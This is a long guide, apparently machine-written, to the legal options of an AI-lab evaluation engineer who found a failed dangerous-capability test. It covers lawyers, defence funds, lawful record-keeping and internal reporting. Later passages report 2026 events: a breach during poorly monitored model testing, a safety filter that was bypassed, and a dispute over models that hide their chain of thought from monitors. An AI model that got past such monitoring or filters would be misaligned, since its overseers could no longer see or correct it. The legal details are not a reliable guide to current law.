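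Psst's encrypted deposit system, the Safe, needs more care. Users can speak to a lawyer immediately, hear from one only if someone else deposits a similar concern, or store a dated note that nobody reads. People who choose either of the first two options confirm that they want legal advice, which supports the claim to privilege. A stored note probably isn't privileged and has only its encryption to protect it. TIME has pointed out that encryption does not help if someone has compromised the user's browser. Users who choose the second option also leave their company and area of work unencrypted so that Psst's lawyers can look for matches.

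### Third Opinion

People who are unsure whether they have seen a problem can send a question anonymously to AIWI's free Third Opinion service through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AIWI and the user agree on which experts in AI, ethics or law to ask, and AIWI passes the answers back without putting the user and the experts in touch.

The engineer in version B could ask, "What results on a bioweapons test should make a developer delay a release?" without revealing the model's actual score, which is a company secret. The answer would still be useful because it gives some idea of what people with similar expertise think, and the law compares the engineer's belief with theirs.

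Neither AIWI's advice on finding a support organisation nor Third Opinion is privileged, so a court could order AIWI to hand over any messages it has not yet deleted. If an expert needs to see the real results, the engineer should ask a lawyer to arrange it, because AIWI says lawyers can bring in technical experts under privilege.

### Fees and defence funds

Private lawyers often charge a contingency fee, a percentage of the money the client recovers, so the client owes no fee if the case brings in nothing. The percentage can be as high as 40%, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. If the SEC collected $10 million and awarded the engineer 20%, the engineer would receive $2 million, and the lawyer could take $800,000 of that. AIWI puts the lawyer's fee at 15 to 30% of the government's recovery, but that range appears to be the whistleblower's share under the False Claims Act, a law against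 defrauding the government.

Firms may charge by the hour when the client has suffered retaliation, which can become expensive. The Government Accountability Project charges a much lower rate than private firms, and nothing while a client is unemployed and without resources. It asks clients to pay litigation costs if a retaliation claim reaches active litigation.

Defence funds give grants, and they decide each case individually:

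- **LASST** pays for lawyers, court costs, responses to subpoenas and technical consultants, but not for living expenses, security or therapy, according to AIWI's *LASST*. Whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need. The fund prefers to pay after the client has incurred the expense.
- **Psst** can pay for legal costs, living expenses during proceedings, security and mental health care, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. Its fund is small and gives only limited help with outside lawyers' fees.
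- **The Signals Network** covers a similar range, as well as temporary relocation and help with changing careers, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. It doesn't cover long-term living expenses. Applications take a day or two, and the applicant needs a lawyer for the formal application but not for the first contact.

These organisations can sometimes also find a free lawyer. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Psst helped Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, find an employment lawyer to sue Meta at no cost to him. None of the three funds supports people who obtained their information illegally, for example by hacking.

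### The first message and the first meeting

The first message only needs to get the engineer an appointment. It should come from a personal device on a private network, through an encrypted service such as Signal or Proton Mail. AIWI advises people writing to LASST to describe the situation in very general terms, say when they are available, and leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality. Neither The Signals Network nor Psst wants attachments. The Signals Network asks for a short timeline and the person's goal, while Psst asks for more detail, sent through the encrypted Safe.

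A safe first message from the engineer might be, "I work at an AI company in California and want legal advice about a safety concern before a release next month." It should leave out the model's name, the test result and any classified information. The engineer should also write it without AI. In Outten & Golden's interview *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* (2026), a partner at the firm describes receiving more and more emails written with AI, in which people tend to promise "a real winner for your firm" instead of telling their story.

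Useful questions for the first meeting include:

- Is this conversation privileged, and do you represent me yet?
- Do you or your organisation have any ties to my employer?
- Which law would protect me, and whom would I have to tell?
- Would telling my manager first help or harm me?
- What may I write down, keep or copy?
- Do my contracts limit what I can say to you or anyone else?
- What deadlines apply if the company punishes me?
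- What will I pay if there is no award?
- What would you do for me if I decided to report against your advice?

The engineer can bring personal copies of the employment contract, confidentiality agreement and equity terms. Confidential test files should stay where they are until the lawyer has advised on them.

### The engineer's first consultation in version B

Suppose the engineer has an hour on the phone with a non-profit lawyer three weeks before the release. The engineer is at home, alone, and begins, "I want to know whether this release breaks the law, and whether I'd be protected if I reported it." This opening makes clear that the engineer is seeking legal advice, which privilege requires. It also helps show that the engineer is investigating a suspected violation, which the trade secret immunity requires.

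The lawyer first asks who the engineer's employer is, to rule out a conflict of interest, and then asks for the events in date order. The engineer ran the test and saw the model fail, but heard only from a colleague that executives ignored the result. The lawyer records these two points separately because a belief based on the engineer's own test is much easier to defend than one based on a colleague's account.

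They then look for a violation that the engineer may have missed. The company's published framework requires "appropriate safeguards" for a model that fails this test. The company has added a filter, but the engineer got around it in an afternoon. The lawyer thinks the company may have broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, but warns that "appropriate" leaves the company a lot of room to argue.

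The rest of the advice depends on what the model did in the test. If it gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, the lawyer thinks SB 53 would probably protect a report to the Attorney General about the danger, and suggests drafting one that leaves out the prompts. If it helped a person plan a cyberattack, the lawyer says the danger alone probably isn't enough for protection under SB 53. The engineer would have to rely on the weaker argument about the framework, and could lose the job with no good legal claim. The engineer could still argue against the release through the usual channels, or accept the risk and report the danger anyway.

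By the end of the call, the engineer has agreed to write an account from memory before speaking to the lawyer again, and not to copy anything or accuse anyone in the meantime. The lawyer will check the contracts and the deadline for any retaliation claim. The engineer has not decided whether to report.

Version B also affects the choice of lawyer. According to AIWI, Psst is used to handling concerns that are "perhaps not illegal" but may put the public at risk. A firm that depends on awards may have less reason to take such a case.

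### Do lawyers favour silence or paying cases?

Some potential whistleblowers reasonably worry that a lawyer will talk them out of reporting, or will be interested only if there is money to be made. A lawyer's duty is to the client, not to the people a dangerous model might hurt, and a client who says nothing is unlikely to be sued. A firm that works for a contingency fee earns nothing from a report that leads to no payment, so it may prefer to present a safety concern as securities fraud. That label could be a poor fit even for version A if the false report never reached investors.

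Non-profit lawyers have less reason to seek awards, though Whistleblower Aid also takes a small share of SEC awards. But Psst and The Signals Network exist to help people disclose information, and both work closely with journalists, so they might see more value in publicity than a cautious client would. These concerns are based on lawyers' incentives, not on evidence of how often they give skewed advice.

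Advice to stay silent is also sometimes correct. In the cyberattack case, a lawyer who warns that the engineer could be fired and have no legal remedy is describing the law, not protecting the company. The client still decides whether to report, and a good lawyer will help with a lawful report even after advising against it.

The engineer can test the advice by asking, "What would you recommend if no award were available?" and "Which facts would change your mind?" A lawyer who can only answer by talking about money is probably the wrong one for version B. If the answers are unconvincing and there is time, the engineer can consult a second lawyer who is paid differently, such as a non-profit lawyer if the first was from a contingency firm, and that conversation would also be privileged.

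## Keeping records and evidence lawfully

The engineer may need to prove months later what happened, perhaps after losing access to the company's systems. A worried employee might do any of five things, with very different legal risks, though people often ask only whether to take documents.

| Act | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down what one saw | A dated log kept at home | Low, if the log leaves out secrets |
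| Noting where a document is | "Team results page, entry for 3 November" | Low |
| Keeping one's own employment papers | Contract, payslips, performance reviews | Low, if the employee got them by a permitted route |
| Copying a document one may already open | Saving the failed test report to a personal drive | Serious: dismissal, a lawsuit, and possibly a criminal charge in California |
| Searching for or recording what one may not | Opening a manager's private folder, or hiding a recorder | Highest: often a crime |

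The engineer can write notes, record where documents are and gather employment papers before speaking to a lawyer. The engineer should get legal advice before copying anything else.

### A dated log

The Tech Worker Handbook recommends recording both the date of the event and the date of writing, which makes it harder for a company to claim that the engineer invented the story after being fired. A good entry also separates what the engineer saw from what others said and what the engineer concluded. It should include facts that count against that conclusion, because a belief is easier to defend as reasonable if the engineer considered such facts at the time.

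In version A, an entry might read:

> I am writing this from memory, at home, at 8.30 pm on Thursday 19 November 2026. On Tuesday 3 November I finished the scheduled run of test 3 and saw the result on the team's results page at about 4 pm. R. saw it too. At noon today I read the company's public safety report, and its description of test 3 on page 14 does not match the result I saw. At about 2 pm today R. told me that "someone senior" had approved page 14, but did not say who. I infer that page 14 is wrong and that whoever approved it may have known the result, but I have no direct evidence that they knew. I don't know whether anyone repeated the test after 3 November, or whether page 14 is about a later version of the model. The result is on the team's results page, in the entry for 3 November. I have not copied it.

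The entry leaves out the model's name, the score, the prompts and the testing method. The engineer can tell a lawyer the score in a privileged conversation. The company might still argue that the mismatch itself is confidential, so the engineer should not show the log to friends or colleagues.

In version B the published report is accurate, so the log should focus on the company's response, including who knew the result before approving the release, when they learned of it, and what reason they gave for going ahead.

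A paper notebook that the engineer bought and keeps at home is enough. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the engineer should add a dated correction and leave the original alone. The engineer should also write as if the company's lawyers will read every page, and leave out insults about managers, which would help only the company. The lawyers can usually demand a private log in a lawsuit, though privilege may cover notes the engineer writes to get a lawyer's advice.

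### Employment papers

California gives current and former employees the right to inspect and copy personnel records about their performance or any grievance concerning them. The employee or a representative can make the request in writing, and the employer normally has 30 days to respond. These records are most useful if the company retaliates. If a manager claims after the disclosure that the employee's work was always poor, a strong review from before the disclosure is good evidence against that claim.

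A performance review can contain secrets, such as the name and abilities of an unreleased model. An engineer who wants a copy should ask for it through the personnel department or a lawyer instead of forwarding the review to a personal email account.

### How courts judge copied documents

American courts have no single rule for employees who copy confidential documents to prove wrongdoing. The leading cases involve fraud against the government or discrimination, so they are only a guide to how a court might treat a report under SB 53.

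In *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company* (Gilman, 2008), a claims adjuster had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. Her lawyers asked her to send "any documents you think might be even remotely helpful to our case". She sent emails about her own performance and customers' claim files, which she hoped would remind her how her supervisor had retaliated against her. The insurer found out and fired her.

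She argued that she had only done what her lawyers asked. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states rejected this argument because she had admitted that none of the documents supported the equal pay claim. It did not matter that she had the files for legitimate work reasons. Gilman wrote that the analysis would have been different if the documents had reasonably supported her claim, or if she had reasonably believed that they did.

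The court also considered whether sending the files was a reasonable way to oppose retaliation. Plunkett Cooney, a law firm, lists the six factors it used:

- how the employee obtained the documents
- whom the employee gave them to
- what they contained, considering both the need for secrecy and their relevance to the alleged wrongdoing
- why the employee handed them over, and in particular whether a formal request in a lawsuit required it
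- how far the employer's privacy policy reached
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

The factors generally weighed against Niswander, according to the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2008). The insurer had also sued her for taking its property but lost that claim in the lower court. An employer can therefore lawfully fire an employee over copied documents even if the employee owes it nothing for them.

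The employee fared much better in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, the company's head of human resources, believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her. She copied company documents and gave them to her lawyers, who used the man's performance appraisal to question a witness. The company fired her, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict of $8,691,689 in her favor.

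In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp*, the court balanced the employee's right to be free of discrimination against the employer's business and privacy interests, according to LexPlug's summary for law students. It considered all the circumstances, including why the employee had copied a document instead of describing it to a lawyer, who could then have requested it.

Quinlan won a large sum, but on narrow grounds. The court found enough evidence that the company had fired her because her lawyers used the appraisal, not because she had copied the documents, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim for Employee*. An employer that acts as soon as it discovers the copying is in a stronger position. The judges split five to two, and Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) called the balancing test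 "murky". Proskauer had filed a brief for an employers' association in the case, but the test's unpredictability is just as much a problem for employees.

### Searching a desk and copying a folder

Two decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, matter more to the engineer. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Company* (Kozinski, 1996), Dennis O'Day had just missed a promotion and blamed his age. He went back to the plant that evening, searched his supervisor's desk, and found a file marked "personal/sensitive". He copied a list that ranked employees for layoff and later showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job.

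O'Day said he was preserving evidence, and the company did regularly destroy such papers. By the time of the lawsuit the handwritten list was gone, and the company produced only a typed and somewhat amended version. The court accepted that he had a legitimate interest in preserving evidence, but decided that this did not explain why he had shown the list to a colleague, or why he needed evidence about layoffs when he had only been refused a promotion.

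The company discovered the copying after O'Day had sued, but it could still use the discovery against him. Under the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner*, misconduct that an employer discovers later does not excuse illegal discrimination, but it can greatly reduce what the employee recovers. The employer must prove that it would have fired the person for the misconduct alone. If it does, the employee generally gets no reinstatement or compensation for future pay, and back pay stops on the day of the discovery. For example, if a company unlawfully fired an engineer in January and discovered copied files in April, back pay would cover about three months, even if the trial were two years later.

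In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (Gould, 2011), the problem was the amount of material copied. Mary Cafasso, chief scientist at a defence contractor, suspected the company of hiding inventions that the government had a right to use. After learning that she was losing her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She looked only at file names and testified that if something seemed relevant, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The folders contained legal advice, a patent application under a government secrecy order, and trade secrets, some belonging to other companies.

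The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, and made her pay part of the company's legal fees. She had been giving information to government investigators, but Judge Gould wrote that this did not excuse taking so many documents. The court saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one. Anyone relying on such an exception would have to show why taking those particular documents was reasonably necessary.

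One document that shows a specific violation is more useful than a large collection that might contain one. The 11 gigabytes also didn't win Cafasso her main case. She alleged fraud under the False Claims Act, but the court found that she had not identified a single false claim for payment. Her lawyers tried to fix the complaint with a 733-page version, which the courts refused to accept.

### One test report, or the whole folder

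Suppose the engineer in version A copies either the report of the failed test or the evaluation team's entire folder and gives the copy only to a lawyer. The *Niswander* factors might apply as follows.

| Factor | One test report | The whole folder |
|---|---|---|
| How the engineer obtained it | Opened it as part of the job | Opened some files for work, but never read most of them |
| Who received it | A lawyer | A lawyer, who now also holds secrets unrelated to the case |
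| Content | The disputed result, perhaps with prompts and methods | A few relevant pages among many secrets, possibly including advice from the company's lawyers |
| Reason | To get advice on one false statement | In case something useful turns up |
| Company policy | Probably forbids the copy | Probably forbids the copy, and the breach is far larger |
| Other ways to preserve it | Usually yes, by noting where it is | Usually yes, by noting where the relevant files are |

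The engineer has a respectable argument for copying the single report, but it would still be a gamble. The last factor counts against the copy, since a note of the report's location may do almost as well. The trade secret immunity may not help much either, because it covers disclosing a secret to a lawyer and does not clearly cover making the copy. (The EU directive is more generous about how whistleblowers acquire information, so the engineer in Dublin has a better case.)

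Copying the folder is close to what Cafasso did. If the engineer's lawyer then reads the company's legal advice in the copy, a California court may remove the lawyer from the case.

In version B, even the single report is harder to justify. It proves a danger, but the courts ask how relevant a document is to *unlawful* conduct, and the release may be lawful. The engineer would need to identify a rule, such as a requirement in the company's own safety framework, and explain how the report helps show that the company broke it.

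The case for copying a record is stronger if the engineer has a specific reason to think it will disappear. If someone has already changed the entry for 3 November, the engineer should write down what changed and call a lawyer the same day. The lawyer might approve keeping one page, or might prefer to demand that the company preserve the file. Niswander's experience shows that a broad request from a lawyer offers little protection, so the engineer should ask whether they may keep that particular page, and how.

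Making a report does not excuse other misconduct. Miller Canfield's *Title VII Does Not Protect Workplace Misconduct* (2026) describes a case from that year in which a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by an emergency medical technician who had complained of harassment. Her employer had fired her for displaying pornographic photographs of two colleagues while on duty. The facts are very different from the engineer's, but the same reasoning could apply to someone who makes a protected report and also copies unrelated files.

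### Which files the engineer may open

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation and to people who "exceed" the authorisation they have. The Supreme Court considered the second group in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work.

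The Court decided that he had not broken this law. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. A bad reason for looking at information they are otherwise entitled to see is not enough. An engineer who opens the test report through their normal account therefore probably does not commit this federal crime, even if company policy allows access only for business purposes.

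The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can make a file off limits, or whether a written policy can too. If someone forgets to lock a folder that everyone knows is only for executives, the engineer should leave it closed. Using a colleague's password, or an old login after leaving the company, is much more clearly unlawful.

California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, is broader. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" its data. The Ninth Circuit decided in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that this can apply to people who were allowed into the system. The law exempts acts within the scope of someone's employment, meaning those reasonably necessary to do their work. Reading the report to finish an evaluation falls within that exemption, but copying it to a personal drive may not. *Van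 Buren* makes it fairly safe for the engineer to read the report, but it doesn't authorize copying it.

Tricking a colleague into opening a file or revealing a password is no safer than technical hacking, and the defence funds that AIWI lists rule it out too.

### Secret recordings

California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. The engineer therefore cannot secretly record a meeting with a manager, even as a participant. Under Penal Code section 632, a first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail. The people recorded can also sue for at least $5,000 per violation, and the engineer generally could not use the recording as evidence in a civil case.

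There is an exception for gathering evidence of a few serious crimes, including extortion, bribery and violent felonies, but it does not cover a false safety report. Some meetings may not be confidential, for example if the company has announced that it is recording them, but the engineer should ask a lawyer before relying on this.

New York and federal law generally let a person record their own conversations, but it is still risky for the engineer's New York colleague to record a call with a manager in California. The California Supreme Court decided in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) that California's rule could apply to calls between California residents and a business in a state that allowed such recordings.

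Planting a device in a room to record other people is even more serious and can also break federal wiretapping law. Mint reported that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, and say searches turned up similar parts and photographs of other areas of the office. These are allegations, and neither the prosecutors nor Mint present the case as whistleblowing. But it suggests how a company and the police might first see an employee with a hidden recorder, whatever the employee's reason.

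The engineer can lawfully get a similar record by writing down the conversation as soon as it ends, with the exact words where possible. For an ordinary work decision, the engineer can also send a short factual email, such as "To confirm, you asked me today not to repeat test 3 before the release." The manager can then correct it, and the company's system keeps a copy. The engineer should get legal advice before sending an email that accuses someone.

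### Do not delete anything

Frightened people often want to delete records, but doing so can turn a lawful situation into a criminal one. Under federal law, destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun.

Deleting evidence can also damage a civil case. Someone who reasonably expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep relevant evidence, including messages on a personal phone. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2019) describes a case in which a federal court in Minnesota ordered defendants to pay money because they had failed to keep text messages after they should have expected litigation. A whistleblower who plans to sue has the same duty, and may know that a lawsuit is likely before the company does.

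Apps that delete messages automatically are therefore a problem. An encrypted app with disappearing messages is a reasonable way to make first contact with a lawyer. But if the engineer and R. have been discussing the false report in one, the engineer should turn the timer off once a dispute seems likely and ask the lawyer what to keep.

An engineer who has already copied company files should not delete them, open them again or send them to anyone. They should tell a lawyer exactly what they took and where it is, and let the lawyer arrange its return. They should also not wipe a work laptop before handing it back, because this may look like an attempt to destroy evidence, even if they only wanted to remove family photographs.

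### Work devices and personal devices

The engineer should assume that the employer can see everything on its systems, including private messages in a workplace chat. Companies can record who opened, printed, downloaded or searched for a file, and when, so a sudden interest in another team's documents may be visible even if the engineer copies nothing.

The engineer should not copy work files to a personal email account, cloud drive, memory stick or outside AI tool. Photographing a screen is also copying, even though the company's systems may not record it. The engineer also should not get around a control that blocks downloads, for example by renaming a file or splitting it into pieces. Doing so would make it very hard to argue later that they had acted openly and in good faith.

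Security teams at AI companies have reason to be suspicious of large downloads. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. A whistleblower's download may look like theft at first, and the company may call the police before it hears the explanation.

Notes about the concern and searches for legal advice belong on a personal device, just as messages to a lawyer do.

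### Getting documents that stay at the company

The test report can still serve as evidence if the engineer leaves it in place. A lawyer can write to the company demanding that it preserve the report, the results page and the related messages. If the company destroys them afterwards, a court can punish it, and may let the jury assume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company. The company will also learn from the letter that a dispute is coming, so the engineer and the lawyer should decide together when to send it.

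If the engineer later sues, the company must normally hand over relevant documents on request, and its staff must answer questions under oath. Trade secrets don't prevent this, because a judge can limit who sees them. Even without a private lawsuit, the SEC and California's Attorney General can demand documents during an investigation, and the police can ask a judge for a search warrant.

The engineer's notes help investigators make a precise demand. A request for "all documents about AI safety" is easy for a company to delay or dispute. It is much harder to avoid a request for the 3 November result of test 3, the page's edit history and every draft of page 14. The engineer can give a lawyer:

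- the document's title or description, date and version number
- the system or folder that contains it
- who wrote it, received it or approved it
- what it should show
- any sign that someone has changed or removed it

Even this list could reveal something confidential, so the engineer should write it for the lawyer and keep it out of work systems.

A weakness of this approach is that someone has to ask for the documents. An agency may decide not to investigate, a lawsuit may never begin, and the company may delete the file before anyone tells it not to. The weakness is greatest in version B, where an agency may see no violation to investigate. But the engineer and R can still testify to what they saw, and a dated log and a colleague's account may persuade an investigator to demand the report.

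## Reporting inside the company

An evaluation engineer has usually already told the company about a failed test by recording the result. In an internal whistleblower report, the engineer explains to someone who can act why the result matters, either because the published safety report is false (version A) or because the planned release endangers people (version B).

### Whom to tell

The engineer's manager is the simplest choice. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 both protect reports to a person with authority over the employee. A manager may be able to delay a release the same day, but may also be the person who approved it.

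A safety or compliance team is further from the decision. Under SB 53, though, a colleague who isn't the engineer's superior counts as a recipient only if they are a covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the reported problem. The head of dangerous-capability testing would probably qualify, but a compliance lawyer with no responsibility for catastrophic risk might not. Section 1102.5 has no such restriction, so this matters mainly in version B. The engineer can avoid the restriction by also sending the report to the manager.

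Many companies also have a hotline, often run by an outside contractor who passes reports on to the company. The hotline mentioned in SB 53 belongs to California's Attorney General, so calling it means reporting to the state.

The board can overrule the chief executive, and a director probably counts as a person with authority over the engineer. But boards meet only a few times a year, and going to them carries some risk. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* in the AI newsletter thezvi.

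### The anonymous channel SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The process covers the same dangers and breaches as the act's protection against retaliation. To use it, employees need only believe in good faith that their information shows one of these, whereas the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief.

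The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. If the report is anonymous, the company needs a system that lets both sides send messages, such as an inbox that the employee opens with a code.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing, but a complaint about "leadership" in general might still reach the executive responsible. If the engineer in version A has good evidence that a particular officer approved the false statement, the report should name that officer.

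The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require an independent investigator. A report made just after a quarterly briefing could take almost three months to reach the board. The act also doesn't expressly say that using the anonymous channel counts as a disclosure to one of the recipients it covers. A court might well decide that it does, but an engineer who wants certainty should ask a lawyer whether to tell the manager too. The Institute for Law & AI points out that only a select group of employees can use the channel.

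### What five AI companies have published

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. Its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, lets any employee use that policy to report a violation of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it. The policy is therefore useful in version B, where the company may have broken its own safety rules without lying. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline and has said its policy protects employees' right to make legally protected disclosures outside the company.

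The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that executive could go to board members instead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so staff should check the current wording.

Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's code of conduct, and Meta has its own. Both are general codes covering breaches of law and company policy, and both companies let employees report anonymously to compliance staff. An engineer could easily use such a code to complain that a safety report is false, but would find it harder to use against a lawful release that seems too dangerous. Because Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta are publicly traded, their boards' audit committees must also accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing.

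xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 refers to whistleblower protection for employees who approach government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That is narrower than SB 53, which does not require the danger to be imminent.

An employee should also read the internal version of the policy, since it may name the investigators and explain how they handle conflicts of interest. A company's promise not to retaliate is useful but may be hard to enforce. If the policy doesn't mention reports to the government, the employee still has whatever rights the law gives.

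### Should the company hear first?

People who recommend reporting internally first usually argue that it is faster and safer than reporting outside the company, and that only the company can fix the problem.

Reporting inside the company can be faster. A manager could have page 14 of the safety report corrected in an afternoon, while the European AI Office may take three months to give feedback. But a company that doesn't want to act can investigate for as long as it likes, so the engineer should decide in advance, with a lawyer, how long to wait before going to an authority.

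Reporting internally protects the company's secrets better than reporting externally, because the information stays with people who are already allowed to see it. The engineer is unlikely to break a confidentiality agreement by telling a manager about a test result. But internal reporting may not be any safer for the engineer's job, since the people who learn of the complaint can fire the engineer.

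The strongest of the three claims is that the company can fix the fault. Only the company can repeat the test, add a safeguard or postpone the release, but it may not do so. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about the Hugging Face breach. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

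OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which it said flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company ran this test itself, with hindsight, but the result suggests the fault was fixable and the employees had told the right people. One case can't show how often internal warnings fail, because the public rarely hears about those that succeed.

The SEC's whistleblower office has reported that about three-quarters of award recipients who worked for the company concerned had first raised the matter internally, or understood that their managers already knew. Telling the company first therefore does not rule out an award. Such figures are often cited in favour of internal reporting, but they don't show that it works, because they count only people who eventually went to the SEC. They leave out employees whose companies fixed the problem, and those who gave up after a manager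 threatened them.

Reporting internally first can also leave people without Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, as it did in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank therefore did not protect him. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. If people who report internally then report to the SEC within 120 days, an SEC rule uses the date of their internal report when considering them for an award, but it does not protect them from dismissal in the meantime. An engineer in version A who thinks the false report misled investors should therefore ask a lawyer about writing to the SEC before telling the manager, or on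 the same day.

Internal reporting makes most sense when the recipient can change the decision, had no part in the wrongdoing and has time to act. In version A, it suits an honest mistake, such as someone copying the wrong result into the report. If a senior executive knew the result and approved page 14 anyway, an internal report mainly warns the person with the most to hide. In version B, the company may already know the result and have accepted the risk. Another report helps if it includes information the decision-makers don't have, for example that the engineer got around the new filter in an afternoon.

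### A written report in version A

After taking legal advice, the engineer might send this from a work account to the manager and the head of dangerous-capability testing:

> I am reporting what I believe is a false statement in our public safety report. According to page 14, the model passed test 3. I ran that test on 3 November and the model failed. The result is in that date's entry on the team's results page. I don't know whether anyone repeated the test, or whether page 14 describes a later version of the model. If neither explains the difference, I believe the statement breaks SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Please tell me in writing by Wednesday 25 November which result page 14 describes, and correct the page if it is wrong. Please also keep the results page, its edit history and the drafts of page 14.

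This report would be hard to dismiss as a technical disagreement, because it identifies one sentence, one result and one law. It also includes the possible innocent explanations, which makes the engineer's belief look more reasonable if one of them turns out to be true. It doesn't accuse anyone of lying, since the engineer has no direct evidence of that, and it leaves out R., the colleague who also saw the result but has not agreed to take part.

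The engineer should not copy in a large mailing list, because the law would not recognise most of its members as recipients, and some might not be allowed to see the result.

In version B, the engineer would replace the false statement with a description of the danger, covering what the model helped the tester do, who could be hurt, and why the planned safeguards are not enough. If the release seems to break the company's framework, the report should quote the relevant sentence.

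### Proving what the report said and when

If the company fires the engineer, the sent email stays on the company's system, but the engineer loses access to it. Forwarding it to a personal account carries the same risks as copying any other company document, because the email contains confidential information.

A lawyer can keep the proof instead. The engineer can go over the report's wording with the lawyer in a privileged conversation before sending it, then tell the lawyer when they sent it and to whom. The lawyer's notes will show the date and content, and the trade secret immunity should cover the conversation in version A.

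At home, the engineer can record the email's date, recipients and subject line in the log, without copying the text. A reply from the manager also helps, even if it only acknowledges the report, because the company then can't easily claim that nobody read it.

Someone using a hotline should write down the case number, the access code and the date of each update. The access code can later help prove who wrote an anonymous report.

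### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had raised safety concerns inside the company, and they and OpenAI disagree about why it fired them.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

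The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report from late October, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Much of it concerns the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which researchers can read for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to read this reasoning. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid model designs that hide more of it. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the internal proposal with Greenblatt, he shared a version with company secrets removed.

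Greenblatt was also involved in the Hugging Face investigation, because METR had hired him to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal.

On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

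Each researcher reports a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

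Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not explain what the problem was.

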